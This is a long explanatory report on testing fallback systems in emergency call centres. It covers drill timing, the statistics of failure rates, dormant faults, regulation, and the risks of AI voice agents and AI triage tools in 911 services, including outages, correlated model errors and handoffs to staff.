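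Suppose that a centre with 60 calls an hour loses its CAD system while its telephones and radio keep working. Managers decide that it must have a working paper system within 15 minutes. They pick a night shift at random and time it:

| Stage | Work | Minutes | Time since the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Staff report frozen screens and the supervisor checks other desks | 2 | 2 |
| Decide | The supervisor orders the switch to paper | 1 | 3 |
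| Act: call takers | Collect packs (2), fill in the first card (3), pass it to a dispatcher (1) | 6 | 9 |
| Act: dispatchers | Print the case lists (3), set up the vehicle boards (5) | 8 | 11 |

Call takers and dispatchers work at the same time, so the total is 11 minutes, which leaves a four-minute margin. The switch is feasible, but doubling the drill time gives 22 minutes, which is far too long.

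The dispatchers are slowest, so managers start with them. The managers set the laptop to print the case lists automatically, which saves two minutes, and have each shift prepare its vehicle cards in advance, which saves three. This cuts the dispatchers' time from eight minutes to three, but the total falls only from 11 minutes to nine because everyone is now waiting for the call takers. Putting a paper pack on every desk saves another two minutes, which brings the total to seven. Twice that is 14, just inside the limit.

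Reactor engineers can calculate the time available from the physics of the plant, but in a call centre it depends partly on how much risk the centre accepts. If one call in ten is for a life-threatening emergency, one such call arrives every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a seven-minute switch is 50%, and during the full 15 minutes it is 78%. The centre therefore also needs a method that works from the first minute, such as having call takers write the address of any dying patient on paper and carry it to a dispatcher. The drill should time this method separately.

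Drills often leave out the slowest part of a real failure, which is detecting the problem and deciding to switch. In the 999 outage of June 2023, those two steps took 61 of the 146 minutes between the first dropped calls and the completed switch. A drill that began with the announcement "the main system has failed, please switch" would have measured neither step.

### What clean drills prove

A fallback can pass twelve drills in a row and still be unreliable. One that fails 22% of the time would pass all twelve about one time in twenty, so twelve clean drills cannot rule out a 22% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

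In general, after *n* drills without failure, the highest chance of failure still consistent with the results is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills without failure | Highest chance of failure not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 52 | 5.6% |
| 299 | 1% |

When a fallback has passed more than about 20 drills without a failure, dividing three by the number of drills gives roughly the upper 95% confidence limit on its chance of failure. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is under 1%, a service needs 299 drills without a failure, which would take about 25 years at one a month. If one drill fails, the total needed rises to 473.

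The figures in the table are upper limits, and the true chance of failure may be much lower. They hold only if drills resemble real emergencies and the fallback stays the same throughout. A new version of the dispatch software or a move to another building makes earlier results much weaker evidence.

Control rooms could gather evidence faster by combining their results. If each of Britain's 144 control rooms ran two comparable drills a year and reported the outcomes, they would produce 288 results, nearly the 299 required. The combined figure would describe the average control room, so it could conceal a badly prepared one. Control rooms could also test the parts of a fallback separately. Engineers can run an automatic switch hundreds of times overnight on a test system, but they cannot repeat tests of a tired shift supervisor in the same way.

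For most services, drills are useful mainly for finding faults to repair. A long run of drills that find no faults may mean that the drills are too easy. Managers who always hold them on Tuesday mornings with the most experienced team will probably learn very little.

### Dormant faults

A dormant fault is a defect in a backup, such as Telstra's wrong numbers, that stays hidden until someone uses or tests the backup. These faults build up between tests, so the frequency of testing matters as much as the kind of test.

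Suppose that a dormant fault arises at random once every two years on average, and that each test finds any fault, which staff repair at once. The share of time during which the backup is broken is then

*U* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*T*/*M*)) / (*T*/*M*)

where *T* is the time between tests and *M* is the average time until a fault arises. For short intervals this is close to *T* / 2*M*, because a fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests.

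The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) recommends different intervals for different parts of a hospital's fallback. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025) is one of eight SAFER guides, which hospitals use to check the safety of their electronic records. Its intervals fit the table below:

| Time between tests | Share of time the backup is broken | What ONC recommends testing this often |
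|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.5% | Read-only copy of patient records |
| One month | 2% | Generator, backup batteries, full restoration of data from the off-site copy |
| Three months | 6% | Standby computer site |
| One year | 21% | Staff, in an unannounced drill |

The percentages assume that a fault arises after two years on average and are not measurements from hospitals. Batteries, software settings and people fail at different rates. A service can estimate its own rate from its test log, which ONC recommends keeping. If monthly tests have found three faults in six years, the average time until a fault arises is about two years.

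Slow repairs can undo much of the benefit of frequent testing. If staff take two weeks to fix each fault, that adds about 2 percentage points to the share of time the backup is broken, as much as the total with monthly testing.

A frequent test may also miss some faults every time. A generator that runs for five minutes each month without trouble may still overheat after an hour under full load. Suppose a backup develops a fault every two years on average, and the monthly test misses one in five. Faults that the test misses would then arise every ten years on average, and after five years without a fuller test, there would be a 39% chance that one is present. With a full test once a year, the backup would be broken by such faults only about 5% of the time on average. Services therefore need frequent short tests and occasional thorough ones.

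### What guidance and law require

ONC's guide is unusually specific, but it is only advice. Hospitals rate their own progress on a five-point scale, and following the guide does not guarantee that they comply with any law. The guide labels staff training and testing "required" because a federal rule demands them, while other recommendations carry a grade for the strength of the evidence, so the label is not evidence that drills improve care.

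The unannounced yearly drill would also miss most of the staff, because a full-time worker is on duty for only about 24% of the week. After three yearly drills at random times, 44% of full-time staff employed throughout would never have taken part in one. A ward would need eight or nine drills a year, spread over days and nights, for each person to take part in two on average.

Applying the time-margin method to ONC's figures shows another gap. ONC recommends enough paper forms for at least eight hours and a standby site that staff can activate in under eight hours. It also suggests ordering the activation before the record system has been down for two hours. A hospital that only just met all three recommendations would have its records back after nearly ten hours, about two hours after its forms ran out. The forms should last at least as long as the decision and activation combined, plus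 a margin.

In 2013, the FCC adopted rules requiring the companies that deliver 911 calls to certify each year that they have taken reasonable measures to provide backup power, network monitoring and separate routes for important circuits. This certification helps against cut cables and power failures, but it would not necessarily have revealed that the call counter in Intrado's Colorado hub was close to its limit, or that the hub's alarms had too low a priority.

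British law is more general. Ofcom based its fine on BT on Regulation 9 of the 2022 security regulations and on section 105A of the Communications Act 2003, which requires telecoms companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures. The current form of this duty took effect in October 2022. The general wording lets a company choose tests that suit its own network, but the company may learn only after an outage that they were inadequate.

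The duty applies to telecoms companies, while the control rooms that receive the calls are responsible for their own plans. The UK government's review described government oversight of the control rooms' testing as limited. South East Coast Ambulance Service gave existing staff an eight-hour session on its new paper system. It teaches the system to new recruits and gives everyone a yearly refresher. It planned to audit the procedure after six months and then at regular intervals. But the procedure has no timetable for drills, and a refresher cannot show how many calls an hour a room can handle on paper.

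### A test programme

The test programme below is for the example centre, which receives 60 calls an hour and has a software backup at another site and a paper system. It pairs each possible failure with a test that could reveal it. The generator test interval follows ONC's advice, and the other intervals are judgements based on the arithmetic above.

| What can go wrong | Test | How often |
|---|---|---|
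| Nobody notices the fault | Block test calls from one area without warning the monitoring staff, and time the alarm | Monthly |
| The supervisor waits too long | Freeze training screens without warning, and time the order to switch | Twice a year for each supervisor |
| The switch to the software backup fails | Move 5% of live calls to the backup and return them | Monthly |
| The software backup cannot carry the load | Replay the busiest hour of the year on it | Every three months, and after each upgrade |
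| The same fault stops both systems | Feed damaged and unusual records to offline copies of both | Before every software change |
| Backup power fails | Run the building on its generator at full load for an hour | Monthly |
| Phone numbers are out of date | Dial every number on the backup list | Monthly |
| The paper system is too slow | Simulate 100 calls an hour for at least an hour | Twice a year |
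| Dispatchers lose track of crews | During the simulation, compare the boards with the crews' true positions | Twice a year |
| Requests disappear between services | Hold a joint drill in which the receiving service must name the unit it is sending | Twice a year |
| Staff cannot return to normal | Type the simulation's cards into a training copy of the CAD and count the errors | Twice a year |

The three tests that use the simulation can be run in one session, which would take one shift a few hours, although a different shift should take part each time. The unannounced drills for supervisors need only a training screen and a few minutes.

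A centre that cannot run the whole programme should start with the contact list, the partial live switch and the supervisors' drills. These need little staff time and cover faults that prolonged real outages: Telstra's wrong numbers, BT's failed switch, and the hours in 2014 when nobody moved Intrado's calls to Miami. The simulation needs the most resources, because it requires volunteers and takes call takers away from real callers, but it is the only test in the table that measures how many calls staff can handle when working on paper. Neighbouring centres could share volunteers and scripts to reduce the work.

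## What changes when the system that fails is an AI model?

The tests described so far show whether a backup works after the normal software stops. An AI model is harder to plan for because it can keep answering callers incorrectly. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals under the headline that 42% of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure combines centres that depend on AI every day with centres that are only considering it. Respondents thought AI should start with routine jobs such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

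### Where emergency services use AI

New Orleans uses AI on its 911 line only to screen for repeat reports of crashes. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the line, can receive hundreds of calls about a single rush-hour crash. The district says the AI answers only when every call taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) reports that the AI asks callers whether they are calling about that crash, and any answer other than "yes", in any language, puts them back in the queue for a person. Callers who say yes are told that the centre knows about the crash and that they may hang up unless they were involved or have more to report. The centre still records the call.

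An earlier version of Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026) said the AI would answer calls "instead of a human". OPCD called it highly inaccurate and the newspaper corrected it, but national media had already repeated the story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

The AI has nevertheless answered calls about an emergency. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. The AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and the centre recorded the attack as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds, according to GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. The article does not explain how the calls met the conditions for the AI to answer. Perhaps another crash had already been recorded nearby, or the tool was following a looser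 rule at the time. A human call taker might also have assumed it was a crash from a caller's first words.

Seattle's fire department uses AI software from the Danish company Corti to listen to every 911 medical call. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that the software looks for patients who could go to a nurse line in Texas and, since December 2023, has sent the dispatcher a live pop-up message. The dispatcher decides, and the department does not penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt. Corti credited the prompts in a news release with a 50% rise in referrals, which the department later corrected to 32%.

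A wrong referral can be serious because the nurse line is exempt from the city's ambulance response standards. In 2022, before the live prompts were introduced, a retired woman waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a referral and died in her apartment. The department has no figures showing whether the AI has improved or worsened outcomes.

Voice agents answer non-emergency numbers in several other places. The Willamette Valley centre in Oregon, which takes about 500,000 calls a year, had been leaving non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes, according to Norcross (2026), in *Have a non-emergency?*. In spring 2026 it began testing an agent called Ava on six lines, aiming for it to handle 40% of calls, and a month later it was handling 60.7%. Ava's maker, Aurelian, serves more than 60 agencies, including one in Lake County, Indiana, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911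 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. Arlington County, Virginia, built its own system on Amazon Web Services. It matches the caller's words to a topic, such as a towed car, and offers to text a link, according to Kane, in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*.

| Service | If the AI is unsure | If the AI is wrong | If the AI is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | The caller goes back to the queue for a person | The caller can stay on the line | Not stated |
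| Seattle | Not stated | The dispatcher can ignore the prompt | Not stated |
| Willamette Valley | It transfers the caller | The caller can say "dispatcher" three times | Not stated |
| Lake County | Not stated | A member of staff checks its work | Not stated |
| Arlington County | A caller who rejects its guess goes to a call taker | The caller can opt out at several points | Not stated |
| Benton County, Washington | It transfers urgent or complex calls at once | Staff review its summaries | Not stated |

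The Benton County entries come from Benton County Emergency Services' *Aurelian Call Assistant*. The last column is the same in every row, though some answers are easy to guess. In New Orleans, callers would presumably join the ordinary queue. Seattle's dispatchers worked without prompts before December 2023 and could do so again. But the department also rebuilt its call-taking process with custom Corti software, so an outage might remove more than the prompts.

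An AI on a non-emergency line still does emergency triage, because people don't always choose the right number. During the first 48 hours of a storm, the non-emergency line in Snohomish County, Washington, received about 2,500 calls, and its AI passed 149 of them (6%) to dispatchers as possible emergencies, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One came from a woman whose husband, who had an underlying health condition, was stuck in a chair lift between floors. These calls are evidence against the view of Karl Fasold, OPCD's director, who told Axios that AI is acceptable on the non-emergency line because "if it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience".

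### When the model is running but wrong

Nobody has published how many emergencies these voice agents miss. The closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers compared the urgency AI models assigned to medical cases with a doctor's judgement or an agreed reference.

The worst result came from ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions (960 responses). It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, usually towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. This is worrying for emergency services because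 friends or relatives often make the call.

Newer general-purpose models did better on breathing problems in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. Among 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Two small tests had even better results. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three AI tools sent no high-risk patient home without urgent care. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, two chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while the National Health Service's online symptom checker missed one.

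Real patients are harder for AI models to triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with the doctors who triaged 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, and the best models chose the same urgency level as the doctors 61.7% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be the doctors' mistakes, but nobody could know which. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that under-triage rates ranged from 2% to 17.2% and that no study attributed serious harm to the AI.

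Triage without AI also misses emergencies. In one urban ambulance system that used a conventional script, under-triage exceeded 10% for allergic reactions, diabetic problems, heart problems and overdoses, according to *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*. The 52% figure is much higher than these rates and the 8% figure is similar, but the studies used different cases and definitions. None of the AI tests involved a voice agent on a live dispatch line, where background noise, panic and poor connections would make the task harder.

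The overall error rate also matters less for a fallback than whether anyone would notice it getting worse. When a dispatch system crashes, staff see a blank screen. If a model starts classifying more heart attacks as indigestion, perhaps because its supplier has updated it, its replies will still be prompt and polite, so staff may not notice the change.

Staff can check whether the AI has begun mishandling more calls by listening to a random sample of those it closed on its own. Suppose it normally mishandles one in 500 of them, and an update raises this to one in 50. A supervisor who reviews 50 calls a day has a 64% chance of hearing at least one bad call on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. However, one bad call in three days is weak evidence of a decline, because the chance of hearing at least one is 26% even if nothing has changed. Waiting for three bad calls in three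 days cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 0.4%, but the supervisor would then miss the real decline 42% of the time.

The random sampling is also time-consuming. Listening to 50 four-minute calls takes three hours and 20 minutes, which would use up all of the time that similar agencies save with the tool, about three hours a day according to Benton County's page.

Searching for calls that probably went wrong takes less work. A centre can list every call the AI handled where the caller rang 911 within the next few hours or an ambulance later went to the address. Reviewing those calls might take minutes. Software can also check every call, as it now does for human operators in Milwaukee, where trainers used to pick calls at random, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026). But if the reviewing software relies on a similar model, it may approve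 the AI's mistakes.

### When the model runs on another company's computers

Most centres send their calls to an outside supplier's AI model, which often runs on computers rented from a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. A fault at either company can stop the service, and control room staff cannot repair it.

The best-documented example began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, at an AWS site in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a timing error in software that updates a database's addresses. The outage spread to other AWS products, including Amazon Connect, which runs call centres. For more than six hours on 20 October, people who rang organisations using Connect got busy tones, error messages or failed connections. Some calls connected but were silent, and others did not reach staff.

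Arlington's non-emergency system uses Connect, and the county moved the phone line onto AWS. If Connect fails in this way, callers lose both the AI and the option to switch to a person, because both depend on the same platform. Kane's paper covers the period up to February 2025, so it cannot show whether Arlington lost calls that day.

CHEMTREC, an American emergency line for chemical spills, lost calls for about 30 minutes during the AWS outage (CHEMTREC, 2025). Its phone system was supposed to switch to a second provider within three minutes, but the outage had also disrupted the service that detects a failure and starts the switch. According to CHEMTREC's timeline, AWS had been having problems for 94 minutes before the phones stopped, which may have been long enough for someone to switch by hand. A service that detects cloud failures should run outside the cloud it monitors.

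In Britain, *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (Digital Health News, 2025) cites one unnamed digital chief at a hospital trust, who said at least ten NHS sites were working without their normal systems on the morning of the outage, some of them on paper. NHS England said its national services were unaffected, but one of the trusts named in the article confirmed a temporary disruption.

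These were failures of ordinary cloud software, and none of the accounts mentions an AI triage tool. Google's June 2025 outage came closer to involving one. It stopped the company's platform for running AI models and its software for automated call centres for nearly four hours, according to Today Headline's *Google Cloud outage disrupts AI services used in healthcare*. Hospitals use those products, but the article doesn't name any that were affected.

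AWS had built its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system did not respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid answers, so the bypass failed and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Similarly, a bypass that starts only when a call goes unanswered would fail if an AI agent picked up the phone and said nothing.

Cloud services are generally reliable, and Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025 — but worst cases worsen* (2026) found that their availability improved in 2025 except in the worst outages. But a cloud fault affects many places at once. If Aurelian's service stopped, more than 60 agencies could lose their voice agents at the same time, and a centre that relied on a neighbour for help might find the neighbour overloaded for the same reason. Fairfax County, Virginia, which tested its own AI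 assistant in August 2025, says it has a backup agreement with Nashville, Tennessee. The distance protects both partners against storms and cut cables, but sharing an AI supplier would undo some of that benefit.

AI may also be making simultaneous failures more likely. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email, US flights, JPMorgan Chase and others within days of each other. Officials blamed misconfigurations and faulty updates. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI is finding security flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch many systems at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Experts quoted in the article disagreed about whether the outages had a common cause, and nobody has shown one. If Warner is right, the advice to patch the backup some time after the main system will become harder to follow.

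### When a second model makes the same mistakes

Having another company's model check the first model's rankings works as a safeguard only if the two make different mistakes. The same condition applies to separately written software.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 that scored job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, independent wrong guesses would match a third of the time. Models with shared characteristics agreed more, and so did more accurate ones. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

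Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority did not always choose it. Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

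Legal questions and forecasts are very different from emergency calls. The closest evidence on triage is *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which had five models rate emergency patients on a scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5. All five used level 1 far too rarely. The most accurate model assigned it to 1.6% of patients, but the true share was 16.8%. If a second model shares that tendency, it will add the least protection for the sickest patients.

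Suppose two models each under-rank 100 of every 1,000 emergencies. If their errors were independent, both would miss 10 of the same emergencies, and the second model would catch the other 90 that the first one missed. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second model would catch 45, and at 0.77 it would catch 21.

Before buying a second model to check the first, a centre could run both on 500 past emergencies with known outcomes and count the cases that both got wrong. If each missed 50, about five would overlap by chance, and an overlap of 30 or 40 would mean that the second model is hardly worth having. Three fixed questions about breathing, consciousness and severe bleeding, with the answers handled by ordinary software, might be a better check because they do not depend on a language model.

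Human judgement varies more than a model's, which is usually a fault but can help a patient who has been under-triaged. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, a study of telephone triage in England, found that the odds of potential under-triage differed about eightfold between clinicians at the two ends of the usual range, and sixteenfold on another definition. A patient whose condition one clinician underestimates may ring back and reach a better one, whereas a patient who rings back with the same story and reaches the same model will probably get the same answer.

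### When requests for help arrive together

An AI agent that is unsure passes the caller to a person. Managers can staff for these handoffs if they come at a steady rate, but many things that confuse a model affect all its callers at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the requests came so close together that staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service that evening. The same staff could keep up on an ordinary day, because dark traffic lights are rare and seldom occur all at once.

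The comparison with emergency calls is loose, since a stationary taxi is a nuisance and a caller on hold may be dying, but the arithmetic is similar. Aurelian has had Ava hold 300 conversations at once in training. If 6% of 300 callers needed a person, as in Snohomish County's storm, 18 transfers could arrive together in a room with six call takers. Without the AI, those 18 might have been waiting on hold among people with questions about parking, so finding them quickly is a real gain, provided somebody is free to answer.

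Spare staff are the main protection. A centre can also tell the AI about the cause of the problem, as Waymo said it would do for its cars. Once a supervisor confirms a power cut, for example, the AI can give callers the known facts and stop referring every question about it to staff. The New Orleans tool already works like this for crashes.

### Handing a caller to a person

The services above use very different triggers for transferring a call to a person. TMJ4 reports that in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, words such as "fire" or "smoke", or sounds that suggest an emergency, send a call straight to a dispatcher. Willamette Valley's agent transfers a call if it detects a gunshot or if the caller says "dispatcher" three times. One request should be enough, because a frightened person may hang up before making a third.

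At least some of the triggers for transferring a call to a person should be fixed rules that run outside the model, because a model that misclassifies a heart attack may also give a misleading confidence score. Suitable triggers include a few danger words, a request for a person, ten seconds of silence, two failures to understand the caller, and a limit of perhaps 90 seconds for a call without a clear topic. These numbers are judgements, and a centre should adjust them after listening to its own calls.

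It would also help to let the model raise a call's urgency but never lower it. A relative's remark that "she's probably just tired" could then not make the system downgrade an emergency. The drawback is more over-triage, and every unnecessary transfer takes a call taker's time. *AcuityBench* (2026) found that models already often rank mild cases too high, while still ranking some true emergencies too low.

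The person who takes over needs the caller's number, location and language, the caller's own words about the problem, and the reason for the transfer. They also need to know what the AI has already told the caller, who may believe help is on the way. An AI's label for the incident should appear as unconfirmed, so that the dispatcher does not treat a guess such as "hit-and-run" as fact. The call taker should then confirm the address and the main problem aloud, which takes a few seconds and catches transcription errors.

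Callers should also keep their place in the queue. New Orleans returns people to the 911 queue, but it is unclear from Tyler's account whether they go to the front or the back. In a long queue, going to the back could add several minutes to the wait. In Kitsap County, Washington, the AI tells people with a possible emergency to stay on the line for a transfer or hang up and dial 911, according to KIRO 7. Offering both options is sensible in case the transfer fails.

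The phone system, not the AI supplier, should decide when to bypass the AI. If the AI has not answered within ten seconds, the call should go directly to staff. As the AWS outage showed, an answered call may still be silent, so a test call every few minutes should check for a spoken reply that makes sense. The supervisor also needs one control that takes the AI off every line, and should test it by using it for a few minutes each month.

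Dialling 911 is an obvious way around an AI that answers only the non-emergency number, but it adds routine calls to the emergency line at a bad time. When Oakland's phones failed in October 2026, the same fault hit the city's 311 service, and officials told residents to call 911 about downed power lines and flooding, CBS News reported.

### Example: an AI that takes 40% of calls, then stops

Suppose a centre receives 60 calls an hour, and each would take a person four minutes. An AI handles 40% of them, the Willamette Valley target, and leaves 36 for the staff. The table uses the same waiting formula as the staffing calculations above. Its last column assumes that 14 of the 60 calls are emergencies, close to Arlington County's proportion in 2022, and that staff always answer those first.

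| Call takers on shift | Average wait, AI working | Average wait, AI stopped | Emergency callers' wait, AI stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 seconds | 34 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 10 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 33 seconds |
| 4 | 43 seconds | Grows without limit | 78 seconds |

A manager who looks only at ordinary days can easily justify cutting the shift from six people to four. With four people and the AI working, callers wait 43 seconds on average, only nine seconds longer than with six people and no AI. When the AI stops, four people can clear exactly 60 calls an hour, which leaves no spare capacity, and the queue grows.

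Emergency callers then wait more than a minute although they have priority, because all four call takers are in the middle of other calls. A supervisor could tell staff to cut short any routine call when the emergency line rings. The same English study found 66% higher odds of potential under-triage in calls of under five minutes than in calls of 10 to 15 minutes, so staff should hurry only the calls they are confident are routine. (Some of those calls may have been short because the case seemed simple, so haste may not be the cause.)

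If the AI fails during a storm, even six people may not be enough. Snohomish County's non-emergency calls tripled during a storm. If the AI's 24 calls an hour rose to 72 and the other 36 calls stayed the same, the six staff would face 108 calls an hour and could answer 90. If the fault also disabled the dispatch software and each call took eight minutes on paper, they could answer 45.

The quickest remedy is a recorded message on the non-emergency line, stored on the centre's own phone equipment. It would tell callers to ring 911 if anyone is in danger and otherwise to report online or try again later. If every caller the AI would have served followed that advice, the load would immediately return to 36 calls an hour. But some callers would misjudge their own emergency. If Snohomish County's 6% rate applied, one or two of the 24 callers the AI would have served each hour might need urgent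 help.

The other remedy is to keep two people in reserve on every shift. They could normally review the AI's calls, follow up on its reports and train colleagues, then move to the phones within a minute if the AI stops. This also keeps them in practice, since people lose skills that they leave to a machine. Two seats around the clock need about nine employees, so a centre that keeps this reserve will not save much on salaries, but it will have shorter waits and a tested fallback.

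### Relief for short-staffed centres, and its price

Many centres cannot fill their existing posts. In GovTech, Fasold estimates that New Orleans is about 40% short of full staffing, and he credits the crash tool with saving at least two hours of call takers' time a day. Police1's *How this AI assistant can create situational clarity*, an article sponsored by an AI vendor, reports an informal survey in which 94% of centres had the same people answering emergency and non-emergency calls. In those centres, a call about a parked car can delay one about a fire.

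Published estimates of diverted calls should be read with caution. Arlington projected that its automated service would divert 103,928 calls a year, about 39% of its 264,414 administrative calls in 2022. Measured administrative calls fell by 22,167 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, equivalent to about 44,000 over a full year. The county added more topics later in 2024, which may explain part of the gap. Some people who used the automated service may also have called back to speak to someone. Snohomish County's official SNO911 page claims a cut of "up to 70% or more" in the non-emergency calls that reach dispatchers, which sets neither a minimum nor a maximum. None of these sources measures whether people with emergencies got a faster answer.

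One objection to AI is that it removes the people a fallback needs. Officials in New Orleans, Lake County and Snohomish County deny that it will replace staff. But Milwaukee's director defended his $64,000-a-year call-review software by comparing it with the cost of eight to 13 extra employees. Kevin De Liban, a critic of AI in public services, warned in Beekman's article that tight budgets could push cities from AI assistants to AI agents that replace the human voice.

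An AI failure can do more harm the longer a centre has used the system. A centre with 40% of its posts empty would struggle without AI too, so a failure soon after installation only returns callers to the old queues, after a period of better service. Over the years, however, a city council may stop funding posts that have stood empty while the service ran well, and experienced people leave. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers* gives annual turnover among dispatchers as 15% to 30%, citing their professional body. At that rate, if everyone is equally likely to leave, between 39% and 66% of the staff after three years will have joined since the AI arrived and will never have handled the full load.

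Whether a centre keeps its human fallback depends more on its budget than on the software. A council could approve an AI contract on condition that the centre keeps enough staff to answer every emergency call when the AI is off, and proves it in a drill twice a year. If the centre cannot do this even now, the council should know before it signs.

### The EU AI Act and American rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI and puts its strictest duties on others it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, point 5(d), these include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritizes police, fire or medical crews, or triages emergency patients.

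Article 6 of the EU AI Act lets a provider avoid the high-risk category if its system does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act does not bind American services, but their tools show how hard this exemption is to apply. The supplier of a tool like New Orleans's could argue that asking one question about a known crash is a narrow task, and a regulator could reply that the answer determines whether the caller speaks to a person. Seattle's dispatchers make every decision themselves, but the fire department's medical director credited the prompts with the rise in referrals, which suggests that the prompts do influence decisions. A voice agent on a non-emergency line is also hard to classify, because it was not built for emergency calls but has to recognise them.

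Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act matter most for fallbacks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot when it is behaving oddly, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and as much resilience to faults as possible. Providers may achieve that resilience through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but a backup is only one option.

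Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But nothing in these articles requires enough staff to do the AI's work after someone stops it. The centre in the example, with four call takers and a well-trained supervisor, could stop the system as Article 14 intends and still have a growing queue.

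These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which can include medical devices. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, so some emergency services may have longer.

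The United States has no equivalent. GovTech reported little national policy on AI in emergency response, and neither Fasold nor the two computer scientists it interviewed knew of any city policy in New Orleans. White House guidance from 2025 treats AI in safety-critical functions of emergency services as high-impact and calls for testing and human oversight. But the guidance applies only to federal agencies, and most 911 centres belong to cities, counties or states. The FCC's reliability rules apply to the companies that deliver 911 calls, so they would not ordinarily cover an AI that a centre uses after the call arrives.

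Local rules can fill some of the gap if officials apply them. A Seattle ordinance requires a review of technology that observes or analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. When Beekman's article appeared in June 2026, the city had not reviewed the fire department's AI under that ordinance, although live prompts had been in use for two and a half years.
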